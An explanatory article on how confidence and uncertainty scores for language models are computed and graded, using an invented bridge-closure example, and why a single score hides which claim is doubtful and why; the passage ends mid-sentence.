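# Where a language model's uncertainty comes from, and what a single confidence score leaves out

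## What does a language model's confidence score measure?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones, so developers and researchers often attach a confidence score to an answer, a single number that estimates how likely the answer is to be right. Some use an uncertainty score instead, which is higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. An application can use either score to decide when to decline a question, refer it to a person, or pass it to a stronger model.

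In an entirely invented example, somebody asks a model why the Ostrel Bridge closed. The model answers that the bridge was unsafe, that it closed in March 2019, that the cracks were in the eastern pier, and that repairs cost 4.2 million euros. The answer contains four claims, meaning statements that somebody could judge true or false separately. The main claim is that the bridge was unsafe. The date, the pier and the cost are supporting details, which may be wrong while the main claim is right. An application that prints "70% confident" beside this answer gives one number for all four claims.

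### How a model produces an answer

A language model, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define it, assigns a probability to each possible next word given the words so far. After "So long and thanks for", the model in their textbook example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Strictly speaking the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

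$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose.

The program then picks a token, either by always taking the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding, or by sampling. To sample, it draws a random number between 0 and 1. In the textbook example, a draw below 0.44 gives "all", a draw between 0.44 and 0.77 gives "the", and so on. The program appends the chosen token to the text, the model computes new probabilities, and the process repeats until the answer ends. One early draw can therefore change the rest of the answer, and the same question can get different answers on different runs, a variation called decoding randomness.

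The probability a model gives a token depends partly on the temperature. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe a toy customer-service system that chooses among four next tokens. At a temperature of 1, the top token has a probability of 0.637. This rises to 0.869 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at a temperature of 2, although the network's raw scores are the same in all three cases.

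A language model's token probabilities describe text. A probability of 0.8 for "2019" after "the bridge closed in March" is the model's estimate that this token comes next. Whether it is also good evidence of when the bridge closed is an empirical question. Some version of this gap between the score and the facts exists for every confidence score.

### Four ways to get a score

The cheapest score is the probability of the answer itself. For an answer $s$ to a question $x$, it is the product of the probabilities of the tokens:

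$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

If the model gives "March" a probability of 0.5 and then "2019" a probability of 0.8, the date gets their product, 0.4. Each further token multiplies the total by a number no greater than one, and long answers therefore score low merely because they are long. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each come to about 0.36. The usual fix is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which brings that answer back to 0.95. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this fix in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* and concede that it has some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

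The score also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four question-answering datasets. They held each answer fixed and measured the geometric mean of its token probabilities twice, first after the bare question and then after the longer prompt that had produced the answer. The average score rose from 0.149 to 0.732. The models' knowledge was the same both times, so a token probability is hard to interpret without its prompt.

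A different approach is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Suppose ten sampled answers to the Ostrel question, each worded differently, fall into three groups by meaning. Six answers give the unsafe structure as the reason, three give a lack of traffic, and one gives a dispute over ownership. The agreement score is the share of answers in the largest group, which is 0.6 here.

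Semantic entropy starts from the same groups and measures the whole spread. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the method, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further. They put two answers in the same group if each logically implies the other in the context of the question, a judgement they leave to another language model. Then they compute the entropy, a standard measure of spread, over the groups:

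$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability of group $c$. The full method computes it from token probabilities, and a simpler "discrete" version uses the share of the samples in each group. For the Ostrel answers the discrete version gives

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

Ten answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings would give 2.30. Without the grouping, the ten different wordings would also have given 2.30, which indicates maximum uncertainty. Unlike the agreement score, entropy also reflects how much the dissenting answers differ from one another. If the four dissenting answers all gave the same reason, the entropy would be 0.67, and if they gave four different reasons, it would be 1.23, but agreement would be 0.6 in both cases.

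Semantic entropy is a property of the question, though, rather than of any particular answer, so a user who received the lone answer about ownership would see the same 0.90 as a user who received the majority answer. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reserves "uncertainty" for this sort of measure and "confidence" for a score tied to one answer, but notes that researchers often use the words interchangeably.

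Both sampling scores depend on judging which answers mean the same thing. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the grouping step separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and so marked a correct answer as doubtful. A more serious limit is that sampling measures only consistency. Farquhar and colleagues claim only to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. If a model has learned a false reason for the closure and repeats it in all ten samples, the semantic entropy is zero.

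The remaining method is to ask the model for a percentage. This needs no access to the model's internals and no repeated sampling, which makes it attractive for commercial systems. But the percentage is also generated text, and it can reflect the wording of the request as well as the answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished four-option questions and asked for a probability with each answer. It graded them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random and stating 25% every time scores 0.1875. The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. Five of the 15 did worse than this baseline, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Percentages from small models can be even less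 informative. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when a prompt simply asks for a percentage, whether or not they are right.

### How researchers grade a score

A score can be good in two ways. It can be accurate as a probability, or it can put answers in a useful order.

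Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If 100 answers each have a score of 70% and 70 of them are right, the score is calibrated at that level. If only 50 are right, it is overconfident.

Some models are well calibrated without being trained for it. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found that the agreement score is well calibrated for base models, which have only learned to predict text. They argue that if a base model put 70% of its probability on its most probable meaning across some set of questions but was right on only 60% of them, shifting a little probability away from that meaning would improve its predictions, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. This explanation assumes that the model can predict how likely each meaning is before it writes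 the first word. They also found that the calibration breaks down after reinforcement learning turns a base model into an instruction-following one, and when a model reasons step by step before answering. Most assistants that people use have been through at least this reinforcement learning, so an agreement score of 0.6 from one of them should not be read as a 60% chance of being right.

AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model gives two wrong answers, with uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones, with scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one, and the wrong answer has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so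 the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The prediction rejection ratio, or PRR, measures how much quality improves when a system throws out its most uncertain answers first. Here are the same five answers, with the accuracy of those that remain after each rejection:

| Answers rejected | Rejecting by the score | Perfect rejection | Random rejection, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
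| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.803 | 0.870 | 0.600 |

PRR is the score's gain over random rejection divided by the largest possible gain. Here that is (0.803 − 0.600) / (0.870 − 0.600), or about 0.75. Random rejection gets 0, perfect rejection gets 1, and a negative value means the score does worse than random rejection. Unlike AUROC, PRR also works when quality is a matter of degree, as with a translation or a summary.

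Calibration and ranking can come apart completely. A model that is right 60% of the time and attaches "60%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC is 0.5. The opposite case turned up when Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis and estimate its chance of settling each one. Over the 87 conjectures that survived an audit, its average estimate was 61.7%. It settled nine, or 10.3%. Yet the AUROC was 0.714. Among the 17 conjectures that it had rated at 75% or more it settled 23.5%, against 7.1% of the others. A mathematician could have used those numbers to decide what to try first, and would have gone badly wrong by taking them at face value. (Nine successes is a small number to rank by, and the model had discarded everything it rated below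 50%.)

No single kind of score performs best everywhere. Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, against 0.691 for entropy without the grouping, across 30 combinations of task and model. The models date from 2023, so the gap between the methods is now more informative than the AUROC values themselves. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) compared many scores by PRR in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* and found that performance depended heavily on answer length. For answers of one or two characters, the plain probability of the answer reached 0.71, ahead of the sampling methods. For answers of more than about 210 characters, it fell to 0.26, while a measure of agreement in meaning between pairs of samples held at 0.63.

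Even a fair comparison between two confidence scores can depend on procedure. In Kim and Kang's experiment, changing the prompt raised the average AUROC of the token probability from 0.568 to 0.757, while that of the models' stated percentages stayed at 0.702. The stated percentages therefore looked better than the token probability under the first prompt and worse under the second. The ranking clearly reversed in 8 of the 20 pairings of model and dataset.

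### Which part is doubtful, and why

Suppose the Ostrel answer comes with a perfectly calibrated score of 0.6. The user knows to be careful, but may still have two questions.

A single score leaves out the location of the uncertainty, meaning which part of the answer is doubtful. The model may be reliable about the unsafe structure and the eastern pier but nearly guessing at the cost. The user then has only the cost to check and can rely on the rest.

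A single confidence score also leaves out why that part of the answer is doubtful. Researchers traditionally divide uncertainty into two categories by its source, though they dispute how well this division fits language models. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the world, so a better model would not remove it. Tomorrow's temperature is an example. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, so learning more could remove it. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that got the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2 wrong.

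Even when the user knows which part of an answer the model is uncertain about, the uncertainty can have different sources. If the model is uncertain about the 4.2 million euros for the Ostrel Bridge, it may never have learned the figure, and the user should look it up. Or it may have learned two figures, one for the pier and one for the whole bridge, and the question did not specify which repairs. In that case, the user should ask a more precise question.

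## Why does one score not show where the uncertainty comes from?

Suppose a method estimates the model's confidence in each of the four claims about the Ostrel Bridge: 0.98 that the bridge was unsafe, 0.95 that it closed in March 2019, 0.90 that the cracks were in the eastern pier, and 0.17 that the repairs cost 4.2 million euros. The average is 0.75. If the confidence were 0.75 in every claim, the average would be the same, but each claim would have a one-in-four chance of being wrong, so checking the cost alone would not be enough.

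Multiplying the four numbers gives the two answers different scores, 0.14 and 0.32. If the claims are independent, these are the chances that each whole answer is right. They show the user that the first answer is more likely to contain a mistake, but not that the mistake is probably in the cost. Reporting only the lowest number has the same limit. The baseline scores in *U-Space* (2026) include the average entropy over all the tokens of a response and the entropy of its most uncertain token. A doubtful figure that barely changes the average can determine the maximum, but the user still can't tell from the score which token produced it.

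If we swap two of the values, so that the claim that the structure is unsafe gets 0.17 and the claim about cost gets 0.98, the average, the product and the minimum all stay the same. But the main claim is probably false, and the user should not rely on the answer at all. Any formula that ignores the order of the claims will give these two answers the same score.

In this example, the only reason the score doesn't show which of the four claims are uncertain is that it combines them into one number. Four separate scores would show this, provided that a method can score each claim separately. The source of the uncertainty is harder to recover, because the model's answers may not contain that information.

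### Two terms in one total

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) groups answers by meaning and compares two distributions over them. The model's distribution, $p$, is how often the model gives each answer. The true distribution, $p^*$, is how likely each answer really is. If the question is which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks, the true distribution puts all the probability on insulin. If the question is which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, the probability is spread unevenly across metformin, sulfonylureas, DPP-4 inhibitors and others.

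They define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between the two distributions, a standard measure of how badly $p$ predicts answers that come from $p^*$. It splits exactly into two terms:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*_y \ln p_y}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{-\sum_y p^*_y \ln p^*_y}_{\text{entropy of the true answers}} + \underbrace{\sum_y p^*_y \ln \frac{p^*_y}{p_y}}_{\text{divergence of the model}}$$

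The entropy of the true answers is the aleatoric part, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's is the epistemic part. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ more. Someone deciding whether to trust the model wants to know the divergence.

Semantic entropy is neither of these terms. It is the entropy of $p$, the model's own answers, and anyone can compute it without knowing $p^*$. Whether it is a good stand-in for the divergence depends on the question, as a case with only two possible answers, A and B, makes clear:

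| Model's probabilities for A and B | True probabilities | Entropy of the model's answers | Entropy of the true answers | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 1, 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 1, 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 1.61 |

A model that answers A half the time and B half the time has no error if the true distribution is also 50/50. If only A is right, the same model has an error of ln 2, or about 0.69. Its semantic entropy and total uncertainty are both 0.69 in either case, so even someone who could measure the total could not tell which case applied. A model that nearly always answers A has an entropy close to zero, whether A is the only right answer or the model has missed half of the true distribution.

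### Why scores work when there is one right answer

Most tests of confidence scores use questions with a single right answer. The entropy of the true answers is then zero, and the divergence reduces to $-\ln p$ of the right answer, so the model can be wrong only by giving the right answer too little probability. Tomov and colleagues prove two theorems about this case that together explain why semantic entropy and related measures have done well in those tests.

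The first is that high entropy guarantees a high divergence. If a model spreads its probability widely, no answer can have much of it, including the right one. The ten sampled answers about the Ostrel Bridge gave three reasons for the closure and had an entropy of 0.90. With three possible reasons and that much entropy, no reason can have a probability above about 0.64. If the bridge closed for exactly one of them, the divergence is at least −ln 0.64, or about 0.44, whichever reason it was.

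The other theorem covers low entropy, where the guarantee is only probabilistic. A model with low entropy has put most of its probability on one answer. If that answer is right, the divergence is small, and if it is wrong, the divergence is very large. But a model that was often confidently wrong would have a high average loss, so a low average loss limits how often this can happen:

$$\Pr(\text{low divergence} \mid \text{low entropy}) \ge 1 - \frac{\bar{L}}{-\ln(1-\gamma)\,\Pr(\text{low entropy})}$$

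Here $\bar{L}$ is the average of $-\ln p$ for the right answers, and $\gamma$ is the smallest probability that the top answer can have when the entropy is below the chosen threshold. With two answers at 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.056. If that is the threshold, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and every confident mistake has a loss of at least 4.6. If 80% of the model's predictions fall below the threshold and its average loss is 0.2, at least 94% of those confident predictions must be right. With an average loss of 2, the guarantee falls to about 46%. The bound is therefore strong only when the average loss is low, and it applies to predictions on average. A model that meets it can still have learned a false reason for the closure and repeat it in every sample.

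### Why they fail when there may be several

Both theorems assume that there is one right answer. Tomov and colleagues prove that without this assumption, no score computed from the model's distribution can recover the divergence. For any model distribution over $K$ answers, the divergence is zero if the truth is identical to it. If instead the only right answer is the one to which the model gave the least probability, the divergence is at least $\ln K$, because the smallest of $K$ probabilities cannot be greater than $1/K$. The model's distribution is the same in both cases, so any score computed from it is also the same.

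For the Ostrel answers, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence is zero if those shares are the true ones and 2.30 if the ownership dispute is the only correct reason. Semantic entropy is 0.90 and the agreement score is 0.6 in both cases, so reporting both scores, or even all three shares, would not distinguish them. This is a more serious limitation than the problem with averaging, where the separate numbers did contain the answer.

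A natural response is to ask several models and treat their disagreement as a sign of ignorance, which is the idea behind the Bayesian decomposition of uncertainty. The disagreement runs into a similar problem. Let two models each be certain, one of A and the other of B. They disagree as much as two models can, but if the truth is 50/50, their average is a perfect prediction. (The example is a little kind to the pair, since each model on its own is badly off.)

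The right reading of the score depends on the entropy of the true answers, which is normally unknown. If it were known, ambiguity alone would not be a problem. For example, if a question were known to have ten equally good answers, a model that always gave the same one would be suspect, because its low entropy would be a sign of high divergence from the true distribution.

One way to separate a model's own error from unavoidable uncertainty is to simulate the world that generates the answers. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated worlds in which hidden factors decide, for example, whether a company defaults on its debt. A model reads a memo that omits some of those factors. Because the rules of the simulation are known, Dai and colleagues can calculate the exact probability of default given the memo, which is 0.123 in one case. They can then subtract the loss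 that no reader of the memo could have avoided, which leaves the loss due to the model's own error. A real company either defaults or doesn't, and we can't calculate the exact probability from that one outcome, so we can't do the subtraction for that case.

### Estimating the true distribution for real questions

Tomov and colleagues wanted to test their argument on real questions, so they had to estimate the true distribution. They started from two existing datasets. MAQA (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) has 2,042 questions that each require more than one answer, such as who judged the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*. AmbigQA has questions with several plausible answers, often because the question is ambiguous.

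To build the datasets MAQA\*, with 468 questions, and AmbigQA\*, with 2,553, researchers first had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite each question to ask for a single answer. For example, "What are the essential components of the fire triangle?" became a request for one component. They then searched about 65 million short passages of English Wikipedia for each valid answer together with a keyword from the question. Another language model checked that each matching passage stated the fact, and the researchers discarded any question with an answer that had no matches. They used each answer's share of the matches as its estimated probability. For the fire triangle, heat had 31 matches, fuel 32 and oxygen 25, which gives 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions.

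They then tested six versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. For each score, they measured the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher score also has the higher divergence. As with AUROC, a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For comparison, they used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with one accepted answer each.

| | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
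|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

On MAQA\*, both scores are close to useless for this purpose. A method designed for questions with several answers did no better, at 0.53 to 0.60. The largest differences were between model sizes. From the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to the 27-billion one, semantic entropy's performance rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. Tomov and colleagues suggest that a small model's varied answers are often just guesses, so variety still indicates ignorance, while a large model is more likely to give varied answers because it knows several good ones.

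The choice of target weakens these figures. For a question that asks for the name of a princess in *Frozen*, the estimated truth is 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna, based on how often Wikipedia mentions each. A model that says Elsa 99% of the time has a divergence of about 0.9 by this measure, more than a model split between a right answer and a wrong one. But Elsa is a good answer for a user who asked for one princess. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that a language model with unlimited data would approach these frequencies. The near-random results are therefore evidence that scores do not track how closely a model's distribution matches Wikipedia's, but they do not show that scores fail to detect wrong answers.

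The impossibility argument still holds if the target is correctness. A model that answers A half the time and B half the time is always right if both answers are acceptable, but wrong half the time if only A is. Its distribution is the same in both cases. With correctness as the target, it is still unclear how much this matters in practice.

Yang and colleagues had found a milder effect with the original MAQA questions. As the number of valid answers grew, the model's probability for its top answer fell, while the combined probability of its top five stayed about the same, as one would expect from a model that knows several answers. The entropy of the first token of each answer became less useful, with an average AUROC of 0.68 on world-knowledge questions, against 0.75 for those with a single answer. Agreement between repeated responses remained almost as useful, at 0.79 against 0.81, probably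 because Yang and colleagues asked for all the answers at once. A model that knows the three judges can give the same three names every time, so the complete list acts as a single right answer. Asking for only one judge makes the question ambiguous again, because any of the three names is correct.

### The same question in three versions

Comparing TriviaQA with MAQA\* also means comparing different questions, which may differ in difficulty or topic. *Why Don't You Know?* removes most of that problem. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), researchers from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and QAIRU took questions from MAQA and wrote three versions of each:

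- A clear question with one right answer. Any uncertainty comes from a knowledge gap, meaning that the model lacks the fact or fails to retrieve it.
- A question with several valid answers that asks for any one of them, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." This adds output variability, the spread among answers that are all correct.
- A question with a crucial detail removed, for instance one about a language of "that region" with no hint of which region. This adds input ambiguity.

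GPT-5 drafted the questions, and graduate students accepted, edited or rejected each one. The ambiguous versions needed the most work, with edits to 218 of the 592 drafts. The final dataset has 539 matched triplets, or 1,617 questions.

The researchers tested 16 scores on five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. The scores included token probabilities, measures of agreement between samples, combinations of the two, and stated percentages. For the ambiguous questions, only a request for clarification counted as correct. They mixed these questions with the clear ones, so a good score had to rank right answers to clear questions as the safest and put both wrong answers and answers to ambiguous questions below them. These are some of the prediction rejection ratios (PRR), averaged over the five models:

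| Score | Clear, one answer | Several valid answers | Clear and ambiguous mixed | All three mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated percentage | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |

Semantic Density, the best score on the clear questions, measures how much of the sampled answers' probability belongs to answers close in meaning to the model's answer. It lost about two fifths of its PRR when there were several valid answers and a third when ambiguous questions were added. On average, all 16 scores fell in all three harder settings. With several valid answers, semantic entropy was the best of the 16, with a PRR of 0.429, so choosing a different score would have recovered little of the loss.

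Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. When questions had several valid answers, Semantic Density fell from 0.814 to 0.320 for Llama 3.3 70B but rose slightly for Qwen 2.5 14B, from 0.470 to 0.490. Seven of the 16 scores improved for Qwen and four for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers suggest this is because a small model may have learned only one of the valid answers and repeat it, while a large one has learned several and varies its answers. That fits the results for different sizes of Gemma on MAQA\*, although neither study directly tested which answers the models had learned. When the researchers mixed all three versions, every score fell for every model.

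GPT-4.1's stated percentages had a PRR of 0.855 on the clear questions and 0.295 on those with several valid answers. The model got only 28 of the 539 clear questions and 44 of the others wrong, so ranking a few mistakes differently could change both figures considerably.

The study also includes a limited test of two newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. Their token probabilities are not available, so the researchers could use only five of the scores. All five fell in every harder setting for both models. The best score for GPT-5.4, which measures how widely the sampled answers scatter in meaning, fell from 0.745 to 0.392 with several valid answers and 0.435 with ambiguous questions included. The best score for GPT-5.6, based on the average similarity between samples, fell from 0.623 to 0.180 and 0.202 in the same two settings. GPT-5.4's stated confidence percentages lost much less,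 from 0.625 to 0.475 and 0.577, and were the best of its five scores in all three harder settings. The problem therefore persists in these reasoning models, and a model's own estimate may suffer less from it than the spread of its answers, but two models and five scores are too few to support further conclusions.

### Two opposite errors

Several valid answers make a score too high. If a question has $N$ equally good answers and the model knows all of them, each gets a probability of $1/N$. The usual uncertainty score for an answer is $-\ln p$, which comes to

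$$-\ln \frac{1}{N} = \ln N$$

When a model divides its probability equally among the valid answers to a question, its uncertainty, measured as entropy in nats, is 0 for one answer, 0.69 for two and 2.30 for ten. A model that is asked for a desert animal and divides its probability equally among ten of them is certain to be right, yet its uncertainty is 2.30. A model that guesses among ten dates for the closure of the Ostrel Bridge has the same uncertainty and is wrong nine times out of ten. Sampling does not distinguish the two cases, because ten samples will show the same disagreement in both. Combining token probabilities with agreement between samples does not help either, because both measures make the animal look as unreliable as the date.

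The uncertainty scores in *Why Don't You Know?* were too low for ambiguous questions. The model in the earlier example has learned one repair cost for the pier and another for the whole bridge. If it always assumes the question is about the whole bridge, it will give the same figure ten times with high token probabilities. Semantic entropy is then zero, although the user may have meant the pier. In the experiment, the models' answers to ambiguous questions had lower uncertainty scores than their wrong answers to clear questions, so a system that rejected the most uncertain answers first would tend to keep the answers to ambiguous questions.

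The models almost never asked what the user meant. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.5% of the ambiguous questions, Qwen for 0.7%, and the other three for none. The researchers say they did not instruct the models on whether to ask, but their prompt told the models to answer in one sentence and "Provide only the answer". A prompt that invited questions would probably have produced more of them. The scores' failure to flag the ambiguity still matters, because a score is most useful when the model has not raised the problem itself.

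Ambiguity can also raise an uncertainty score. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) give the example of asking how many levels the game Pac-Man has. The answer is 256 in total, or 21 if one counts only the levels before the difficulty stops rising. They trained a small network to predict errors from semantic entropy, and it estimated a 73.8% chance of a wrong answer to this question, even though they accepted either number. The spread between the two readings made the score too high.

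The difference probably lies in whether the model switches between readings from one sample to the next. Ambiguity looks like ignorance if the model switches, and like knowledge if it settles on one reading. The score is therefore poor evidence of whether a question is ambiguous. Staliūnaitė and colleagues measured this directly with Llama 3.1 8B. Semantic entropy identified the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA with an AUROC of 0.54, and none of the other five uncertainty scores they tried did better than 0.55.

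### The case for a single score

A single score is still useful. When questions are clear and have one answer, it ranks answers well, and the two theorems give a reason to expect this to continue. Staliūnaitė and colleagues combined six scores into one prediction of error for Qwen3 14B and reached a PRR of 0.787 on TriviaQA and 0.555 on AmbigQA. Even the AmbigQA result is well above random rejection, as are the values of around 0.4 in the matched-triplet study. Using these scores to reject doubtful answers would still improve the accuracy of the rest, but by less than results from clear questions suggest.

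How much a developer should worry depends largely on the questions the system gets. A system that reads the date from an invoice nearly always has one right answer to find, but a general assistant is more likely to get ambiguous questions. AmbigQA found that more than half of natural queries are ambiguous in some way, as cited by Staliūnaitė and colleagues. They also put the share of ambiguous questions at about 16% in TriviaQA, a dataset that researchers commonly treat as clear.

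The source of the uncertainty also matters when the application can respond in more than one way. If the only alternative to answering is to pass the question to a person, a single score may be all the application can use. With more options, the right response depends on the source. If the model lacks the knowledge, the system should look the fact up or decline to answer. If the question is ambiguous, it should ask the user what they meant, and if there are several valid answers, it can give one of them. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about systems in which one component passes its result to another. A low score signals a risk to the next component, but often doesn't show whether it should search again, check the result or ask for clarification.

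### What a better score could repair

A better score could repair much of the ranking. The impossibility result applies only to scores that use only the model's distribution over answers, and a score could also use the question's wording. The words "Name one of" show that several answers are acceptable, so a score that took them into account could rate each of the ten desert animals as almost certainly right. Someone who knew that there were ten equally good answers could subtract ln 10 from the token score. Stated percentages can in principle use such evidence, but on average they lost the most when there were several valid answers. Staliūnaitė and colleagues recovered part of the ranking by adding an estimate of how ambiguous each question was. If the model always interprets a question the same way, more samples will not expose an ambiguity, so a method has to examine the question itself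 or try different versions of it.

But even a perfect score would not identify the source of the uncertainty. Suppose the 4.2 million euros has a 50% chance of being wrong. A perfect score would be 0.5 whether the model had learned two conflicting figures for the same repairs or had guessed which repairs the user meant, because the score measures only the chance that the answer is right.

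## What would a fuller account of uncertainty have to report?

In a conversation, a language model can do more than attach a confidence score to its answer. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, propose that it first ask the user about anything unclear and look up missing information. If it is still uncertain, they also propose that it explain why, give the options and say what further information would help. If a user asked what the Ostrel Bridge repairs cost, such a system might give 1.1 million euros for the pier and 4.2 million for the whole bridge, and ask which figure the user needs.

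The model should list as few options as it can while still covering every likely answer. A reply that listed every cost from 1 to 10 million euros would rarely be wrong, but it would usually be too broad to help. Kirchhof and colleagues add that the options must reflect the model's internal state, not just a list that was common in its training data. The model should also limit how many questions it asks, because too many will lose the user's interest. But if it asks none, it has to give a long, vague answer or silently fill the gaps with its own assumptions.

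This is a research proposal, and it does not test whether people make better decisions with such replies. It also keeps plain numbers, which a program can compare with a threshold more easily than it can interpret an explanation.

### What each field is for

The bridge answer contains four claims, and the reasons for doubt may differ between them, so a full report needs a row for each claim. To keep the rows short, the report should include a field only if a different entry could change what the user does.

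Each row starts with the claim, worded so that somebody could check it without the rest of the answer. The row then gives the claim's role, either main claim or supporting detail, because the user can drop a doubtful detail but not a doubtful main claim. The role depends on the question. The repair cost is a detail if the user asked why the bridge closed, but it is the main claim if the user asked about the city's budget.

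Confidence helps a user decide whether a claim is worth checking. Suppose a check takes five minutes and always finds a mistake if there is one, while an undetected mistake wastes an hour. Checking then saves time on average whenever the chance of a mistake is above 5/60, or about 8%. With the earlier confidences, the claims about the cost (0.17) and the pier (0.90) are worth checking, but those about the date (0.95) and the unsafe structure (0.98) are not. If a mistake about the structure would waste ten hours, the threshold for that claim falls below 1%, and it becomes worth checking too.

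A confidence score for a number also needs a range, because otherwise it's unclear which values count as right. By the usual rounding convention, "4.2 million euros" means a cost between 4.15 and 4.25 million. A model could have a confidence of 0.17 in that range and 0.90 in a range of 2 to 9 million, and the wider range is good enough for a reader who only wants the order of magnitude. The unit matters for the same reason, since 4.2 million euros before tax is a different sum from 4.2 million after tax.

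Knowing why a model is uncertain helps in choosing a remedy, such as running a search or clarifying the question. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty caused by missing documents or ambiguity from uncertainty caused by a lack of capability, which remains even when the model has all the information it needs. Searching or clarifying would not help with a lack of capability, so the system should pass the question to a stronger model or a person.

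The evidence field records what the claim is based on. Two claims may both have a confidence of 0.90, even though one is based on an inspection report the system found and the other only on the model's memory. The user can open the report and may have information about it that the model lacks, for instance that the city later withdrew it.

The last field names what would settle the matter. It is more specific than the source of the uncertainty. A user who reads "knowledge gap" knows to look something up, but needs an entry like "the city's 2020 accounts" to know where. The field can also state that the records no longer exist, in which case the user can stop looking.

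### When one claim depends on another

The question about the Ostrel Bridge assumes that the bridge closed. None of the four claims states this separately, but if the bridge never closed, the closing date is false, and so is the cost of the repairs supposedly made during the closure.

Suppose, for this example only, that the probability that the bridge closed at all is just 0.80. If it did close, the date has a 0.95 chance of being right and the cost a 0.90 chance, independently of each other. Then

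$$P(\text{date right}) = 0.80 \times 0.95 = 0.76$$

$$P(\text{cost right}) = 0.80 \times 0.90 = 0.72$$

Both numbers are correct, but together they are misleading. A user who treats the claims as independent will multiply their chances of being wrong, 0.24 and 0.28, and conclude that both are wrong with a probability of about 0.07. The actual probability is about 0.20, which is the 0.20 chance that the bridge never closed plus the 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.10 chance of two separate mistakes. The expected number of mistakes is 0.52 either way, but dependence makes the two mistakes more likely to occur together.

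It also changes what the user should conclude from a check:

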